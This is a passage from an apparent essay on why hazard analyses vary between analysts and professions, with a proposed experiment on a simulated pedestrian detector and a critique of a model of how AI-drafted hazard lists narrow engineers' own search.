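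The researchers call the first column recall, which would normally mean the share of all the true requirements that a method found, but the three figures add up to 100%. Either no two groups wrote the same requirement, or the researchers counted duplicates as separate entries, which seems more likely. In that case, the column shows only the relative length of each method's list. The coverage of different types is better evidence for STPA, although its lead over FMEA there is small.

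Each method had only three sessions, and no two groups used the same method on the same system, so the experiment can't show whether two STPA groups would have agreed with each other more closely than the two hospital teams did. The students also had little experience with safety analysis, and experienced engineers might depend less on the method.

Evidence from the chemical industry suggests that agreed methods reduce variation in results. In *Benchmark risk analysis models*, Dutch participants used five sets of tools to calculate the risks of the same imaginary plant. Their results were largely within a factor of ten of each other, much closer than in earlier exercises. The results differed more where methods for calculating an accident's effects were less established. If the same holds for learned components, which have few established methods, analysts should disagree about them more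 than about conventional parts.

In *Safety Practice and its Practitioners*, Gleirscher and Nyokabi (2018) surveyed 124 safety practitioners, including some researchers and consultants. The responses suggest that safety decisions depend mainly on expert opinion and on project memory, meaning what a company knows from its earlier projects. They also cite seven earlier interviews with practitioners from aviation, rail and the car industry, who thought their methods were just about adequate but could easily become insufficient for complex future systems. In online discussions over four years, practitioners worried about whether their hazard analyses were complete.

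Relying on experience is reasonable when there is plenty of it. A company that has built brakes for 40 years knows most of the ways they fail. But it has little experience with a new kind of pedestrian detector, so its risk analysis depends more on whose opinion it asks.

### Assigned perspectives and real disciplines

*Improving Risk Analysis Practices in Governmental Organizations* (Sulaman, 2015) reports an experiment on how people's viewpoint affects the risks they find. In it, 43 people looked for risks in a software-controlled train door. Some used a traditional method, while others analysed the door from the viewpoint of a given role, such as system engineer, tester or user. The people with roles identified more relevant risks, but they did not list fewer irrelevant ones, and they found the method harder to use.

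This is encouraging because it suggests that people can notice more without changing profession. But it is only indirect evidence of a cognition gap. Someone asked to think like a tester for an hour doesn't have a tester's memories of past failures, so real testers might differ more from real users than the participants did. A role is also partly a prompt, like a guide word, and may help just by giving people somewhere to start.

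Experts within one field can disagree because they start from different principles. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three mental-health experts rated the safety and quality of an AI system's answers. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected differences between the answers. The rest came from disagreement between the experts and measurement error. When one expert gave a high score, others tended to give a low one, and they disagreed most about the items with the highest stakes. The experts held different views about what an AI system should do for a patient, so clearer definitions of the rating scale would probably not have resolved their disagreement.

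A cognition gap would produce this kind of pattern, because people with different principles disagree in the same direction each time. Averaging their ratings can give a compromise that none of them would defend, whereas averaging many ratings cancels out much of the disagreement caused by random mistakes. But three experts are too few to tell whether the differences come from their schools of thought or their individual personalities.

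### An experiment with a pedestrian detector

None of these experiments had safety engineers and ML developers separately analyse the same learned component. Such a test is feasible. Here is one way to run it with the published design of SMIRK, the simulated braking system:

1. Recruit 40 safety engineers and 40 ML developers who don't know SMIRK. Each works alone from the same design documents, without the test results.
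2. Ask everyone to list, in their own words, the ways in which the braking system could hurt somebody.
3. Show everyone the same 20 events and ask which are failures. One could be a badly drawn box around a real pedestrian, and another a collision in which the detector made no mistake.
4. Ask how often the detector will miss a pedestrian in various situations, such as at the edge of the frame.
5. Have judges who don't know each author's profession merge the duplicate hazards.

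One quarter of the safety engineers and one quarter of the ML developers would list hazards without help. The second quarter of each profession would receive a glossary, the third a briefing on the car and the model, and the last a payment for each valid hazard. Suppose that, without help, two people in the same profession share 30% of their hazards on average, but a safety engineer and an ML developer share only 15%. If the briefing raises the overlap between professions to 30% and leaves the overlap within each profession unchanged, the professions differed in what they knew about the system. If none of the three measures changes much, a cognition gap is the better explanation. To be sure of that, the researchers would need a further group that received all three measures together.

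In the fourth task, unlike in the hospital and car studies, the right answers were known from SMIRK's test results. The researchers could therefore see which profession came closer to them, as well as whether the two disagreed.

They could also test mixed teams without recruiting anyone else. After the experiment, they could combine the lists of any two participants and count the distinct hazards. If a safety engineer and an ML developer together list more hazards than two safety engineers or two ML developers do, that supports mixing the professions. This would not capture the effects of discussion, which can prompt new ideas but can also let a confident colleague talk someone out of a good one.

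### How an AI draft could narrow the search

What an analyst has read beforehand could matter as much as their profession. Engineers who begin with a language model's draft share a starting point. *The Competence Shadow*, by the independent researcher Umair Siddique, offers a mathematical model of how reading an AI system's analysis first might narrow an engineer's own thinking, which is the "shadow" of the title. The system may cover the standards well but lack experience of how products fail in use.

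The model has four mechanisms, each with a factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the engineer's chance of finding a hazard missing from the draft.

| Mechanism | What happens | Example factor |
|---|---|---|
| Scope framing | The engineer thinks mainly of the kinds of failure already in the draft | 0.8 |
| Attention | Checking the draft leaves less time to look for what is missing | 0.3 |
| Confidence | The engineer doubts, and may drop, a hazard the AI did not list | 0.7 |
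| Time pressure | Managers see a draft appear in minutes and shorten the schedule | 0.6 |

An AI's analysis of a care robot might cover mainly mechanical faults and collisions. An engineer who starts from that analysis may check those entries carefully and never ask how someone with dementia would react to the robot.

Multiplied together, the factors come to about s = 0.10. Suppose that an engineer alone would find a share q_h = 0.85 of all hazards, and the AI finds q_AI = 0.65. If one engineer reviews the AI's draft and keeps everything correct in it, the share they find together is

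Q = q_AI + (1 − q_AI) · s · q_h = 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85 ≈ 0.68

The engineer would have done better without the AI. Siddique compares this arrangement with three others:

| Division of work | Formula | Hazards found |
|---|---|---|
| The AI drafts and an engineer reviews | q_AI + (1 − q_AI) · s · q_h | 68% |
| Three engineers and the AI work separately, then a lead analyst merges the results | 1 − ρ·b − (1 − ρ)(1 − q_h)³(1 − q_AI) | 88% |
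| Engineers do the analysis and the AI does the formatting and cross-referencing | q_h · (1 − ε·δ) | 84% |
| An engineer finishes a first analysis, then the AI looks for gaps | q_h + (1 − q_h) · a · (1 − r) · q_AI | 90% |

In the second row, ρ = 0.3 measures how strongly the analysts' blind spots are linked, and b = 0.4 is the chance of a shared blind spot. In the third, ε = 0.03 is the chance that some of the real analysis gets into the AI's part of the work, and δ = 0.5 is the share of hazards this affects. In the fourth, a = 0.7 is the share of the AI's new findings that the engineer accepts, and r = 0.3 measures how much the engineer's list limits the AI's search.

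All of these numbers are illustrative, as the paper states, and nobody measured them on safety engineers. Some of the comparisons are also less solid than the table suggests:

- **The threshold is wrong.** The paper states that reviewing a draft does no harm if the AI finds at least 74% of hazards. Its own formula gives about 84%.
- **The second row uses three engineers.** The 85% baseline is for one. If the AI found nothing at all, the formula would still give almost 88%, so nearly all of the gain comes from the extra engineers.
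- **The fourth row leaves out time pressure.** The paper says that time pressure affects the engineer's first analysis, but the formula omits it. With the same factor of 0.6, the engineer would find 51% alone and 67% with the AI's help, slightly less than in the first row.

In this model, letting the engineer work before the AI does helps only if managers leave enough time for it. A company that introduced the AI to shorten the schedule would lose the benefit.

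The best experimental support in *The Competence Shadow* is a trial with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on work beyond the AI's abilities. The trial tested consulting tasks, not hazard analysis, and the same tool improved performance on other tasks. The trial's results make a shadow plausible but can't supply the factors in the model. The paper calls for experiments in which safety engineers analyse hazards under each of the four arrangements.

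Testing the language models alone can't replace such experiments. A benchmark like *SAFARI* (2026), which is built from real hazard analyses by certified car-safety engineers, can measure how good a model's draft is, but not what the engineer who reads it will overlook. A company also can't simply check whether its AI is above the threshold, because nobody has a complete list of a new product's hazards.

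Shared drafts would also make the usual estimate of missed hazards less reliable. Suppose two teams start from the same draft, list 50 hazards each and agree on 40. The estimated total is then 50 × 50 / 40, or about 63 hazards, of which the teams have already found 60. The analysis looks almost complete, but the teams may agree only because they started from the same draft.

### Remedies and how well they work

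Two analysts who rate the same hazard should reach the same answer, but two who search for hazards are more useful if their lists differ. Rules that make analysts think alike can therefore improve the rating but hurt the search, so the two tasks need different approaches.

If the hospital had merged its two teams' independent analyses, it would have listed 83 failures instead of 50, or 66% more for twice the work. The merged list still would not have included omitted doses. Khastgir and colleagues consider a second team impractical for carmakers because of the time and staff it needs. That objection is fair if every function is to be analysed twice, but weaker for a pedestrian detector in a car without an attentive driver.

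Shebl and colleagues recommend mixed teams, and the laboratory manager's influence on Team 1 suggests why. But both hospital teams were mixed, so the study could not compare them with a team from a single profession. It does show that a mixed team is not enough by itself. Shebl and colleagues conclude that teams probably need sources besides their own experience, and the hospital's incident reports would have shown these two teams the omitted doses. For a learned component, the equivalent would be a list of the previous model's errors.

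Sulaman's experiment is the best evidence here that a prompt helps people find more risks. The evidence for ready-made lists is weaker. Labunets, Massacci and colleagues (2023) wrote *A new, evidence-based, theory for knowledge reuse in security risk analysis* because no evidence-based theory explained how well threat catalogues help security analysts. Engineers who use a checklist such as CV-HAZOP on a camera system also have little evidence of how well it helps them.

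The rating rules in the pod workshop had mixed results. Ratings varied more widely in the round after the researchers introduced them, partly because each group made its own assumptions about what the rules left out. Much more detailed rules seem to work better. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), eight people assessed security threats to a system that lets AI agents make payments. They practised on two examples and then answered 21 narrow questions about each threat, from which the researchers calculated its severity band. This matched the original assessor's band in 111 of 120 cases. However, the raters did not have to find the threats, and the original assessor could have been wrong.

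Khastgir and colleagues cite a study of a scheme for classifying the human causes of accidents. Training made analysts more consistent, but significant differences remained, even between one person's answers on different occasions. Training could also make an ML developer's hazard list more like a safety engineer's. If it replaced the developer's way of looking at the system instead of adding to it, the two would agree more but might find fewer hazards together.
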